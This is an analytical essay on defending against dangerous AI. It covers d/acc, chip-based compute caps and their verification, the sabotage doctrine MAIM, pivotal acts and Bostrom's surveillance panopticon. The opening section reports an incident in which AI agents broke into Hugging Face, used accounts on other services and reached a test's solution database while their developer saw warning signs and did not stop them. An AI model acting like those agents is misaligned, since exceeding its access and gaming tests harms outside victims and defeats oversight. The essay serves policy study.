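Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company detected and analysed the intrusion into its systems largely with its own AI. When OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already stopped the activity and was using open-source models to reconstruct it. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions more than 17,000 recorded events. OpenAI says its security team also discovered unusual activity internally, but its statement gives no date. Smith's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days* cites Reuters as reporting that OpenAI took several days after the attack to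 connect it with its own agents. OpenAI told Reuters that the story contained inaccuracies but did not identify them.

Hugging Face stopped some of the world's most capable hacking models without having a better model or knowing whose they were, which is encouraging for defenders. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that this took two days, and by then the models had reached the database that held the test's solutions. That delay is tolerable when the loss is the answers to a test, but it would have been far too long if the agents had been ordering a virus.

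The source of the break-in took ten days to become public, even though it was a well-known company with records of what its models had done and good reason to cooperate. A developer who wanted to hide could presumably have stayed unidentified much longer. Until somebody knew where the agents were running, other possible victims had to rely on their own defences. OpenAI later found that the agents had also used accounts on four other services, and was still notifying the owners of affected services in late July.

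The earlier alert is the most worrying part. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June OpenAI staff traced the suspicious activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Barten and Martin had imagined a better outcome, in which an AI passes its safety tests and begins to spread, but separate monitoring systems notice and a crisis centre isolates it in time. OpenAI's monitoring did detect the activity, but the attack still happened two weeks later.

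We can't infer from one incident how often such attacks happen or how many go unnoticed. Even if victims missed nine out of ten, the public would still hear about a case like this one. The incident also doesn't show how an AI would behave if it were trying to take over and had prepared to stay hidden, because these agents were pursuing a narrow goal and left thousands of traces. It is weak evidence about defence against a pathogen, because it involved software, where recovery is comparatively easy.

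The break-in weakens the assumption that a leading developer will be the defender. OpenAI had the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe and encountered the dangerous capability first, but its models used that capability against someone else. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment as much as one of security, and that the underlying behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier.

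### Defences that need no trusted AI

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, wants protection that would work whether or not "the good guys (or good AIs)" were in charge. He calls his programme d/acc, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. He argues that people should speed up inventions that help defenders more than attackers, and prefer those that do not give more power to a central authority. His examples include clean indoor air, vaccines that any modern hospital could make from published instructions, and software with mathematical proofs of security.

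Buterin explains the programme by describing what would go wrong without each part. Acceleration without a preference for defence leaves a constant danger that catastrophe will strike or that somebody will take permanent control by offering protection. Defence under central control fails if the central authority is the source of the danger, and he points out that government-funded research may have caused the COVID-19 pandemic. Defence without acceleration gives up the benefits of growth and rewards whoever secretly breaks the rules.

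The d/acc approach answers Byrnes's worry about trust better than a powerful AI guardian could, because an air filter has no goals that could turn out to be wrong and nobody has to let it break into computers. But d/acc still has to defend against every route to disaster. Buterin names three ways an AI might take over (hacking computers, releasing a plague, and persuading people to trust it or distrust one another) and has a kind of defence for each. Good software security might keep an AI away from existing nuclear missiles, but it would not protect a city once somebody had launched one.

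Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, also prefer defence to control, though they expect less from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue for resilience, which means acting before harm occurs to limit the damage it does. They oppose nonproliferation, or restricting who can obtain powerful models. Like Toner, they think it is hard to enforce as costs fall, and they add that it concentrates AI in a few companies whose failure would affect everybody. If a model escaped anyway, people would have no defences ready.

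They would put most protection outside the model. An AI asked to write a polite email to an accountant cannot tell whether the email is part of a fraud, but a mail filter or a bank may be able to. Such protection should also work to some extent against an AI acting on its own, because the bank does not need to know who is trying to steal the money.

Resilience is a good policy for harms people can recover from, but it is much less satisfactory for a virus that could kill billions, because there might be no second chance to improve the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that AI will change the world over decades, so people will see most dangers coming. If they are right about the speed, the argument for drastic measures is much weaker, because there will be time to raise the limit on how far defences can be hardened in one domain after another.

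Buterin considers the speed of AI progress the most compelling objection to his programme. Some people in AI safety expect AGI within about three years and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, three years after that, which is too soon to rebuild the world's hospitals, software and ventilation. A sudden leap would be worse. Buterin's interview with 80,000 Hours includes a case in which whoever makes one great discovery quickly makes all the others, leaving no rival close enough to resist, and takes over. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's post, thinks Buterin's defences would help against AGI but would only gain months or years before failing against an AI with superhuman planning ability.

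Buterin's first answer is to make people legally liable for the damage their AI causes. He suggests extending this liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while doing catastrophic harm, which would give companies a strong reason to secure their computers and laboratories. But a firm worth $10 million can lose only a thousandth of what a $10 billion disaster would cost, so it will spend too little on prevention unless the law also makes it buy insurance. Buterin acknowledges that some users could not pay, and that liability would not restrain armed forces.

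If he were convinced that liability was too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. He regards both measures as temporary, because the computing power needed for a given AI keeps falling. The defences would have to be ready when the pause ended.

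## Monitoring and halting the development of dangerous AI

Buterin's emergency cut in computing power would last a year or two, while the halt the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants could last for decades. Both plans need someone who knows where the world's AI chips are and can switch them off. Barnett and Scher call this ability an Off Switch, and think governments should build it even if they disagree about when to use it.

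Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Later proposals give much more detail on how to verify compliance.

### Why chips are the choke point

Developers of advanced AI need skilled people, data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone who has the data and algorithms can copy them at almost no cost, but computing power requires physical chips that somebody has to manufacture, ship and plug in. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips.

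Very few companies can make these chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates packaging them with memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory these processors need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret chip factory at present, because it would have to be so large and complicated.

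The chips also use a lot of electricity. Researchers often count them in units of the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 8,000 American homes. Their cooling equipment is large enough to show up in satellite images.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips with uranium, because whoever controls the supply of either can decide who gets the dangerous capability. The comparison works well for manufacturing, where there are even fewer places to watch than in the nuclear industry. It is weaker for finished chips, because there are about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world and most of them do ordinary commercial work. The number of chips needed for a given AI also falls every year, which is why Toner objects to permanent controls.

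### How a halt would work

The most complete plan comes from MIRI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as a multiplication). Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

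This is a strict limit. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, a model that anybody can already download. Three other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined would set the ban at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. The proposed limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous AI. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), researchers also disagree about whether to count only the main training run or also the computing used to improve and run the model afterwards.

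Scher and colleagues' scheme begins with a registry. Governments declare the chips already in their territory, and inspectors follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to the building where it will run. Scher and colleagues include existing chips because they argue that the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, however small a share of the total they are. Registering only new chips would be much easier, and some people argue that new production will soon dwarf the existing stock.

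Owners would then have to move their chips into monitored buildings. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) anywhere else. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable today, but too labour-intensive for constant monitoring. The strictest auditing standard would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests on sample chips and continuous checks for deliberate deception. The researchers who defined it think it isn't feasible yet.

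Anyone planning a training run in the monitored range would report it beforehand. Inspectors would check its methods as well as its size, because an unfamiliar algorithm would be a sign of forbidden research.

They would also have to confirm that the chips were doing what the owner had declared. Cameras and measurements of electricity and network traffic can help distinguish training a new model from running an old one. Inspectors can also rerun part of the declared training. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so an inspector can start from one copy and check whether the result matches the next. If a developer has falsified 5 per cent of a run and inspectors repeat 60 short stretches chosen at random, they have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one false stretch.

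Bookkeeping alone would not be enough, for the same reason it fails in a large plutonium plant. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a site with 10,000 of them can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁶ a year. If inspectors could account for all but 1 per cent of that, the missing 1.3 × 10²⁴ would still exceed MIRI's limit. But inspectors can cut the power to a computing site, a remedy they lack with plutonium. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes known sites the easiest part of the problem, since inspectors still in doubt can shut down the whole building.

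The agreement would also restrict research, because developers could otherwise improve their algorithms until a permitted training run produced a forbidden AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. They propose checking on these people through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They dislike this part of their plan, which is also the part that most resembles surveillance in Bostrom's sense, because it involves watching people for what they know how to do.

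### Chips that nobody declares

Finding hidden chips is much harder than watching declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI identified the buildings for only 15 per cent, though it looked only for very large sites and used only public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

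A million H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, more than any of the proposed limits. It's very unlikely that one owner has them all, but 10,000 of them could exceed MIRI's limit in three days.

Satellites can find large data centres. In one test, a program that examines satellite images recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better, but anyone using satellite images would face the same problem, because a small data centre looks much like any other commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with at least 10,000 H100s are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to conceal them, but they cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

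If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, and any they missed would slowly wear out. But a state could agree to the treaty, keep some of its chips secret and wait until developing dangerous AI took fewer chips.

### The eroding threshold

If efficiency improves by a factor g each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ / gⁿ after n years. The table shows the operations needed at two rates of improvement and the number of H100s that could finish the training in 100 days.

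| Years from now | Operations, at 3-fold a year | H100s | Operations, at 6-fold a year | H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 9,600 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4,800 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 800 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 7.7 × 10²² | 22 |

At 2025 prices, 29,000 H100s cost about $900 million, so inspectors would only have to watch governments and a few dozen companies. After four years of threefold annual improvement, the chips needed would cost $11 million, which many universities, medium-sized firms or a rich cult like Aum Shinrikyo could afford. With sixfold annual improvement, they would cost about $700,000 after four years. The site would also become too small for satellites to find reliably, after about a year at the slower rate or seven months at the faster one.

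These figures leave out cheaper hardware, which at the rate Pilz and colleagues found would divide the four-year costs by another four.

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues. That study's uncertainty range is a little under twofold to a little over fivefold. The figures that Pilz and colleagues cite for image recognition imply a rate of about 2.5-fold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that the rate for language models had reached about fourfold. Assuming a sixfold rate is therefore pessimistic but not absurd, particularly if AI systems begin to do much of the research.

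Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator could keep up with a steady threefold decline by lowering the limit every year, but nobody could plan for another invention like the transformer. Some future approach to AI might need so few chips that counting them would be useless.

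One way to estimate how long the scheme could last is to calculate when 16 H100s, the most anyone could own without monitoring, could train the dangerous AI within a year. If training initially takes 10²⁶ operations, this would happen after about five and a half years if training efficiency improved threefold each year, and after about three and a half if it improved sixfold. If restrictions on research held the improvement to 1.5-fold a year, it would take about 15 years. For the halt to last 20 years, efficiency could improve by no more than about 36 per cent a year.

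The research ban matters as much as the chip registry in a halt meant to last for decades. Scher and colleagues expect that without the ban, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. For a short pause like Buterin's, governments could manage with the registry alone.

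These calculations apply only if nobody has trained the dangerous AI yet. Once somebody has, a thief or a careless company could spread copies of it, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it did. Scher and colleagues want to halt development early because controls on running models would have to be more invasive. AI models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which suggests that AI posing some dangers already exists.

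### A treaty body as the enforcer

An international inspectorate would intrude mainly on companies that own large numbers of chips and on specialist researchers. Most people would never meet an inspector, at least while the threshold stayed high, but a halt would delay medical and other benefits that more capable AI might bring them. Scher and colleagues concede this drawback. They also concede that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections might leak commercial secrets.

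Some critics fear that the agreement would help authoritarian governments by centralizing AI hardware and keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because if somebody built a superintelligence that obeyed orders, one to ten people might control it. Their answer is persuasive to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a reader who thinks it is a century away, or impossible, would be giving up some freedom now to prevent a loss they don't expect.

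The agreement would have to cover nearly every country. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They think the two powers could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join.

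It is less clear who would restrain the two powers themselves. North Korea, which was far weaker than either, left the nuclear treaty and built a bomb. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China would verify each other's enforcement and what should happen if a violation is detected. If China expelled the inspectors, it would still have its chips and might finish a forbidden training run within months. Destroying the existing chips and the factories that make them would lengthen the warning time to perhaps a decade, but it would also end the everyday uses of AI that the agreement is supposed to preserve.

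The draft lets members begin with diplomacy and sanctions and then do whatever is necessary to disrupt a dangerous project. Against a small country, that could mean an air strike like the one on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Against the United States or China, it could mean war, so the agreement is safest when both governments believe that superintelligence would threaten them no matter who built it, because they would then have little reason to cheat.

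### Rivals who threaten sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to restrain one another even without a treaty. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive attempt to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, because the state might lose control of its AI or might keep control and use it against them. The sabotage could range from a covert cyberattack that spoils a training run to a missile strike on a data centre. Because data centres are fairly easy to damage, Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

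The arrangement needs no inspectors and little trust. It applies to the projects of great powers, so Hendrycks and colleagues would deal with terrorists separately, by tracking chips and keeping the most capable models secret.

The nuclear comparison has a weakness. A government that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows that the attack has happened. Under MAIM, a government has to act first, on its own judgement that a rival's training run is about to produce something decisive. It attacks an ordinary commercial project if it acts too early, and the rival may already have the AI if it acts too late.

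Barnett and Scher raise the related objection that MAIM is stable only while states can monitor and sabotage each other's projects. States can probably do both today, because training takes many thousands of chips, but they may not always be able to. The companies' security would also have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, yet weak enough for foreign spies to follow its progress and disrupt it. A threatened state has good reason to hide and fortify its data centres, much as Saddam Hussein hid his nuclear programme after Israel bombed Osirak.

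Hendrycks and colleagues accept that MAIM needs careful maintenance. They recommend that states tell one another in advance how they would respond to particular actions, build data centres far from cities and make them more transparent. A strike on a remote data centre would kill fewer people, and a government that could see inside a rival's data centre would be less likely to mistake a commercial project for a military one. But transparency and agreed warnings require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. If rivals could agree on these measures, they might also be able to agree on limits to AI development.

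A missile strike on Chinese or American soil would carry a serious risk of war, because both countries have nuclear weapons. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme before it produced a bomb, and decided against it. Cyberattacks are less provocative, but they may only delay a project, and the victim might respond with something worse.

### One developer acting alone

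Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has argued that the first developer of a powerful aligned AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, a step he calls a pivotal act. His example in *AGI Ruin* (2022) is an AI that builds tiny machines to melt the world's graphics processors, the kind of chip used to train AI. He meant the example to illustrate how much power a real pivotal act might need, not to recommend it, and he thought the options he took more seriously were too far outside polite discussion to name.

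His reason is close to Byrnes's. If a careful company leaves its rivals alone, a careless one could still build a dangerous AI some months later. Someone who expects every defence to fail and governments to do nothing has few other options.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, objected in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that merely planning such an act does harm. A company that intends to impose its will on the world gives rivals a reason to race and governments a reason to intervene, and makes its safety research harder to trust. The plan could therefore help create the hostile world that was supposed to justify it. Critch would rather have the leading developer show outsiders convincing evidence of the danger and leave enforcement to legitimate institutions, with many people sharing the work.

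Yudkowsky's supporters can reply that institutions might not act in time even when they have the evidence. In 2026, alarm about Anthropic's Mythos Preview brought the American and Chinese governments back to talks, as Critch would hope, but it didn't lead them to limit anyone's training runs.

A pivotal act might involve no surveillance beforehand, but it would be the most intrusive of the three methods because its targets would have no vote, no warning and no way to appeal. It also depends entirely on the AI doing what its makers intend. If it doesn't, they will have ordered a dangerous AI to seize control of the world's computers. A government whose chips suddenly melted would not know whether the attack was over. It might reasonably conclude that a conquest had begun and, if it had nuclear weapons, use them while it still could.

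A government could attempt something similar. Barnett and Scher describe a US National Project, in which the United States races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development everywhere. The US government would have more legal authority than a company, at least at home, but foreign governments would have at least as much reason to fear it.

| | Treaty body | Rival states | One developer or country |
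|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it intrudes on | Chip owners, AI developers and specialist researchers | Other states' AI projects, through spying and sabotage | Everybody who owns advanced chips |
| Main way it could fail | Hidden chips, or a great power that leaves | A wrong guess about a rival's progress | An AI that does not do what its makers want |
| Barnett and Scher's rating of the risk of losing control of AI | Low | Medium | High |
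| Barnett and Scher's rating of the risk of war | Low | High | High |

Barnett and Scher's ratings in the last column are for the US National Project. They have a stake in the comparison, since they favour the halt and helped design MIRI's version of it. Their "low" ratings are also for a halt that is already working, and they list the difficulty of achieving one as a drawback. Still, the order is plausible, because inspectors can correct a mistaken suspicion by visiting a building, but nobody can undo a missile strike or a pivotal act.

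### Where governments stood at the end of 2026

No government has agreed to limit the training of AI. The United States and China began talking about the dangers in 2023. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at their next meeting, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and complained about export controls on chips. Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, says Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. In November 2024, the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

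Talks between the United States and China resumed after Mythos Preview alarmed both governments in the spring of 2026. In September, the two countries agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the dialogue had begun. He said it would let each side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents, and he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

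Even a warning channel needs some of the mechanisms required for verification. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow.

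According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their 19 November meeting in Shenzhen that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that neither government put this in a written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anybody would check compliance. Checking compliance would be much harder than counting chips, because an outsider cannot see whether an officer made a decision or merely approved a machine's.

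Three days before the meeting, the American government tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries' data centres. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected. To enforce these limits, American officials must learn where chips go and who uses them, which is useful practice for a registry. But the limits also encourage China to make its own chips, and a second supply chain would be harder to monitor without Chinese help. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind. He also considers an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is an argument for racing.

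The main commitment within the United States is a voluntary accord between the White House and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they set deadlines on 3 December. By the end of 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models. By the end of January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance. The government's new Super Intelligence Force has also told AI companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

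Auditors and incident reports could become the first parts of an inspection system, but they are still far from one, because the companies choose and pay their own auditors and the accord does not restrict how much computing power they use. MIRI's plan allows countries to begin with confidence-building and transparency and add binding limits later. But if efficiency improves threefold a year, each year spent on the early stages cuts the number of chips a violator needs by two-thirds.

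In November US Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. Trump told the summit in Shenzhen that the technology was "almost completely good" but needed watching. He has said the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, which would presumably include a treaty with inspectors.

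## Universal surveillance, its errors and its dangers

Inspectors can track uranium or AI chips, but a government could stop a weapon made from household goods only by watching everyone who might make one. Bostrom calls one such system the High-tech Panopticon, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which one guard could see into every cell.

### How the High-tech Panopticon would work

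Everybody would wear a "freedom tag" round the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name to remind readers that a government might find other uses for the tag. It would continuously upload encrypted video and sound, and AI would work out what the wearer was doing from hand movements, nearby objects and other clues. If something looked suspicious, the AI would pass the feed to a monitoring station, where a "freedom officer" would watch and listen. The officer could question the wearer through the tag, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. Anyone who carried on after repeated warnings might face arrest.

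People could take the tag off only in places that had enough sensors, including most buildings and vehicles. Software would blur intimate parts of the body and could hide faces and names until investigators needed them. Other people and other AI systems would watch for abuse by the officers. Encryption would not keep the wearer's messages private, because the tag would capture whatever he typed and read.

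In another version, the AI sends an anonymized clip to 100 random citizens, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of the citizens think it needs investigating. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly flagging an innocent clip, and they judged independently, about 3 per cent of innocent clips would reach the authorities. The filter would be useful, but in the easy-nukes world, a clip of somebody assembling a bomb would show 100 strangers how to make one.

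### What it would cost

Bostrom calculates that if the system cost about $140 a person each year, monitoring the whole world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. At market exchange rates, this was slightly too optimistic when he published it in 2019. Monitoring 7.7 billion people would have cost $1.08 trillion, or about 1.2 per cent of that year's output of roughly $88 trillion. His figure is about right for 2026, when monitoring 8.3 billion people would cost $1.16 trillion and the International Monetary Fund estimates world output at somewhat more than $120 trillion.

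The $140 is an assumption about future prices, and nobody sells such a service today. American police forces often pay $1,000 or more a year for each body camera and its storage, and those cameras record only part of a shift. A video stream of one megabit a second produces about four terabytes a year. Even at $15 a terabyte, the disks to keep one copy for a year would cost about $60 a person. Keeping each day's recording for only a day would cost less than 20 cents, so a cheap system would have to delete nearly everything it recorded.

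Staff costs depend on how often the AI refers people to an officer for review. Suppose each review takes three minutes and an officer works 1,800 hours a year for $10,000. If the AI referred every person once a month, eight billion people would need about 2.7 million officers, at about $3 a person each year. If it referred everyone once a day, they would need 81 million officers, at about $100 a person each year. The system is affordable only if the AI can dismiss almost everything it monitors without human review.

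Bostrom thinks that at $140 a person the system might save money by nearly eliminating many crimes, and with them much of the cost of police, courts and prisons. Those savings would depend on the system working as intended.

### Eight million false alarms

Plotters are so rare that even an excellent detector would mostly flag innocent people. The following figures are an illustration, since nobody has built or tested such a detector. Suppose that 8,000 of the world's eight billion people are plotting, which is Bostrom's one in a million, and that over a year the detector catches 99.9 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everybody else. It misses 8 plotters and flags about 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for each plotter it catches. In general,

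innocent people flagged for each plotter caught ≈ f / (s × p)

where f is the share of innocent people flagged, s the share of plotters caught and p the share of the population who are plotters.

| Innocent people wrongly flagged in a year | Number flagged | For each plotter caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 million | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 100 |
| 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1 |

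Bostrom predicts that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would strongly support jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter. To achieve that ratio, the detector would need an error rate of 0.01 per cent a year, or one false alarm per innocent person every 10,000 years. If it wrongly flagged a random 0.1 per cent of people each day, it would flag about 30 per cent of humanity at least once within a year.

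The harm depends on how the authorities respond to an alarm. Investigating 8 million people for 40 hours each would take about 180,000 full-time investigators, which the world could easily afford. But if somebody can build a bomb in an afternoon, the police do not have 40 hours, so they would have to detain suspects first and investigate afterwards. Bostrom mentions two milder responses. The authorities could keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary materials, or make only people on a long list of "individuals of heightened concern" wear the tags.

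Human reviewers would reduce the false alarms but would also let some plotters go. If they correctly cleared 99 per cent of the innocent suspects and mistakenly cleared 1 per cent of the plotters, the number of innocent suspects would fall from 8 million to 80,000, or about ten for each plotter. The number of plotters who escape would rise from 8 to 88. That might be acceptable if each could destroy one city, but the surveillance would be useless if any one of them could release a pathogen that killed billions.

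It is also hard to see how anyone would train the detector. Banks can teach software to recognise credit card fraud because they have millions of examples. In 2006 the engineer Jeff Jonas and the policy analyst Jim Harper pointed out that terrorist attacks are too rare and varied for software to learn a pattern from them. Plots to destroy civilization are much rarer. The tags would at least record what people did with their hands, which is far better evidence than the phone and travel records Jonas and Harper had in mind. For example, there are few innocent reasons to culture a known pathogen in a garage.

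### What real surveillance has achieved

The closest a democracy has come to watching everybody was the US National Security Agency's collection of telephone records. For years the agency gathered the numbers, times and lengths of calls by a large share of Americans, but not what they said. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States. The programme had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, but he was not planning an attack and the FBI might have found him anyway.

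Congress replaced the programme in 2015 with a narrower one, in which telephone companies kept the records and the agency asked for those connected with a suspect. According to the same board, the new programme cost about $100 million over four years and twice produced information that the FBI did not already have, which in one case led to an investigation.

A more selective programme, whose analysts started with a reason to suspect somebody, did much better. In July 2014 the board examined this programme, which intercepted messages to and from about 89,000 foreign targets outside the United States. The board counted about 30 cases in which the interception first revealed an unknown terrorist or plot. The programme still did some harm, because it also collected the messages of Americans who were in touch with the targets.

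The comparison suggests that collecting more data about everybody is a poor substitute for knowing where to look. It doesn't prove that a Panopticon would fail, because call records reveal far less than cameras do, and a programme aimed at very rare attacks could go years without finding one and still be worth having.

AI has greatly improved some kinds of surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. It reported that in the year to September 2025 the cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and raised about 2,000 alerts, only ten of them false. Eight of the ten concerned black people, though ten cases are too few to measure bias. A false-alert rate of one in 300,000 faces is far better than the one in 10,000 that Bostrom's hundred innocents would require. But the cameras have an easier task, because the police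 already know whom they want. The cameras also miss some of these people. In a 2023 test by Britain's National Physical Laboratory, the system recognised about 89 per cent of the listed people who walked past.

Software that has to judge behaviour does worse. France used AI cameras during the 2024 Olympics to look for events such as crowd surges and abandoned bags. An official evaluation found that of 270 alerts about abandoned objects on the railways, 62 per cent were false and 21 were useful. Chicago used street microphones until 2024 in much the way that Bostrom describes. Software picked out sounds that resembled gunfire, a person listened to the recording, and the police sent a patrol. The city's inspector general found that, of about 50,000 alerts from 2020 and 2021, 9 per cent led the police to record evidence of a gun crime. Some of the rest were probably real shots that left no trace.

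The closest match to the full sequence of sensors, software and arrest is in Xinjiang, in western China. A government platform there combines data from cameras, checkpoints, phones and officials' reports, and flags people for the police to investigate. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the police's app in 2019 and found that it treated lawful behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. The same year, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked documents showing that in one week of June 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, and that the authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" camps and criminally detained 706. Better software would not have helped most of these people, because the government wanted to detain them.

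### Building it before anybody needs it

Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a specific danger to appear before building a Panopticon, it could be too late. The system would take many years to build and make reliable, and the warning might be very short. A leading laboratory could publish a paper one week, and the next week a blogger could explain how anybody might use it for mass murder. Governments might then have hours or days to respond.

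He doubts that fear would make them act together quickly enough. Throughout the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet they spent more than $10 trillion on nuclear weapons and achieved only limited disarmament. Some governments might deny that a new danger existed. Others might be unable to explain the danger to the public without revealing how to cause it.

Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly switched off. He admits that such a system, which he calls "turnkey totalitarianism", carries a risk, and quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagined compulsory cameras in every home that the police could turn on only with a warrant. The police might respect the rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when somebody less scrupulous took office.

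He answers that a careful project in calm times might make tyranny less likely if it replaced a careless one that a frightened government would otherwise start in a crisis. The American telephone programme supports his point about frightened governments. President George W. Bush authorized it within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, and it ran without court approval until 2006. But it also outlasted the emergency by more than a decade although it achieved almost nothing, so a system that a government built calmly and then switched on in a panic might be just as hard to switch off.

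A surveillance system kept on standby is also hard to test. Measuring how often a detector misses plotters or accuses innocent people requires running it on a great many people, so a government could not find out whether the system worked without breaking its promise to leave it off and watching everybody. Volunteers and staged plots could help, but real plotters would try much harder to avoid being noticed.

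### What the watchers might do

Bostrom says little about the drawbacks of surveillance because he thinks they are well known, and he warns readers not to take this as a sign that they are minor. He does list several. Despots could use it to protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it to impose its views on everybody. People who thought everything they did was recorded might become bland and conventional. Good safeguards in one country might not help much, because other governments could copy the system without them.

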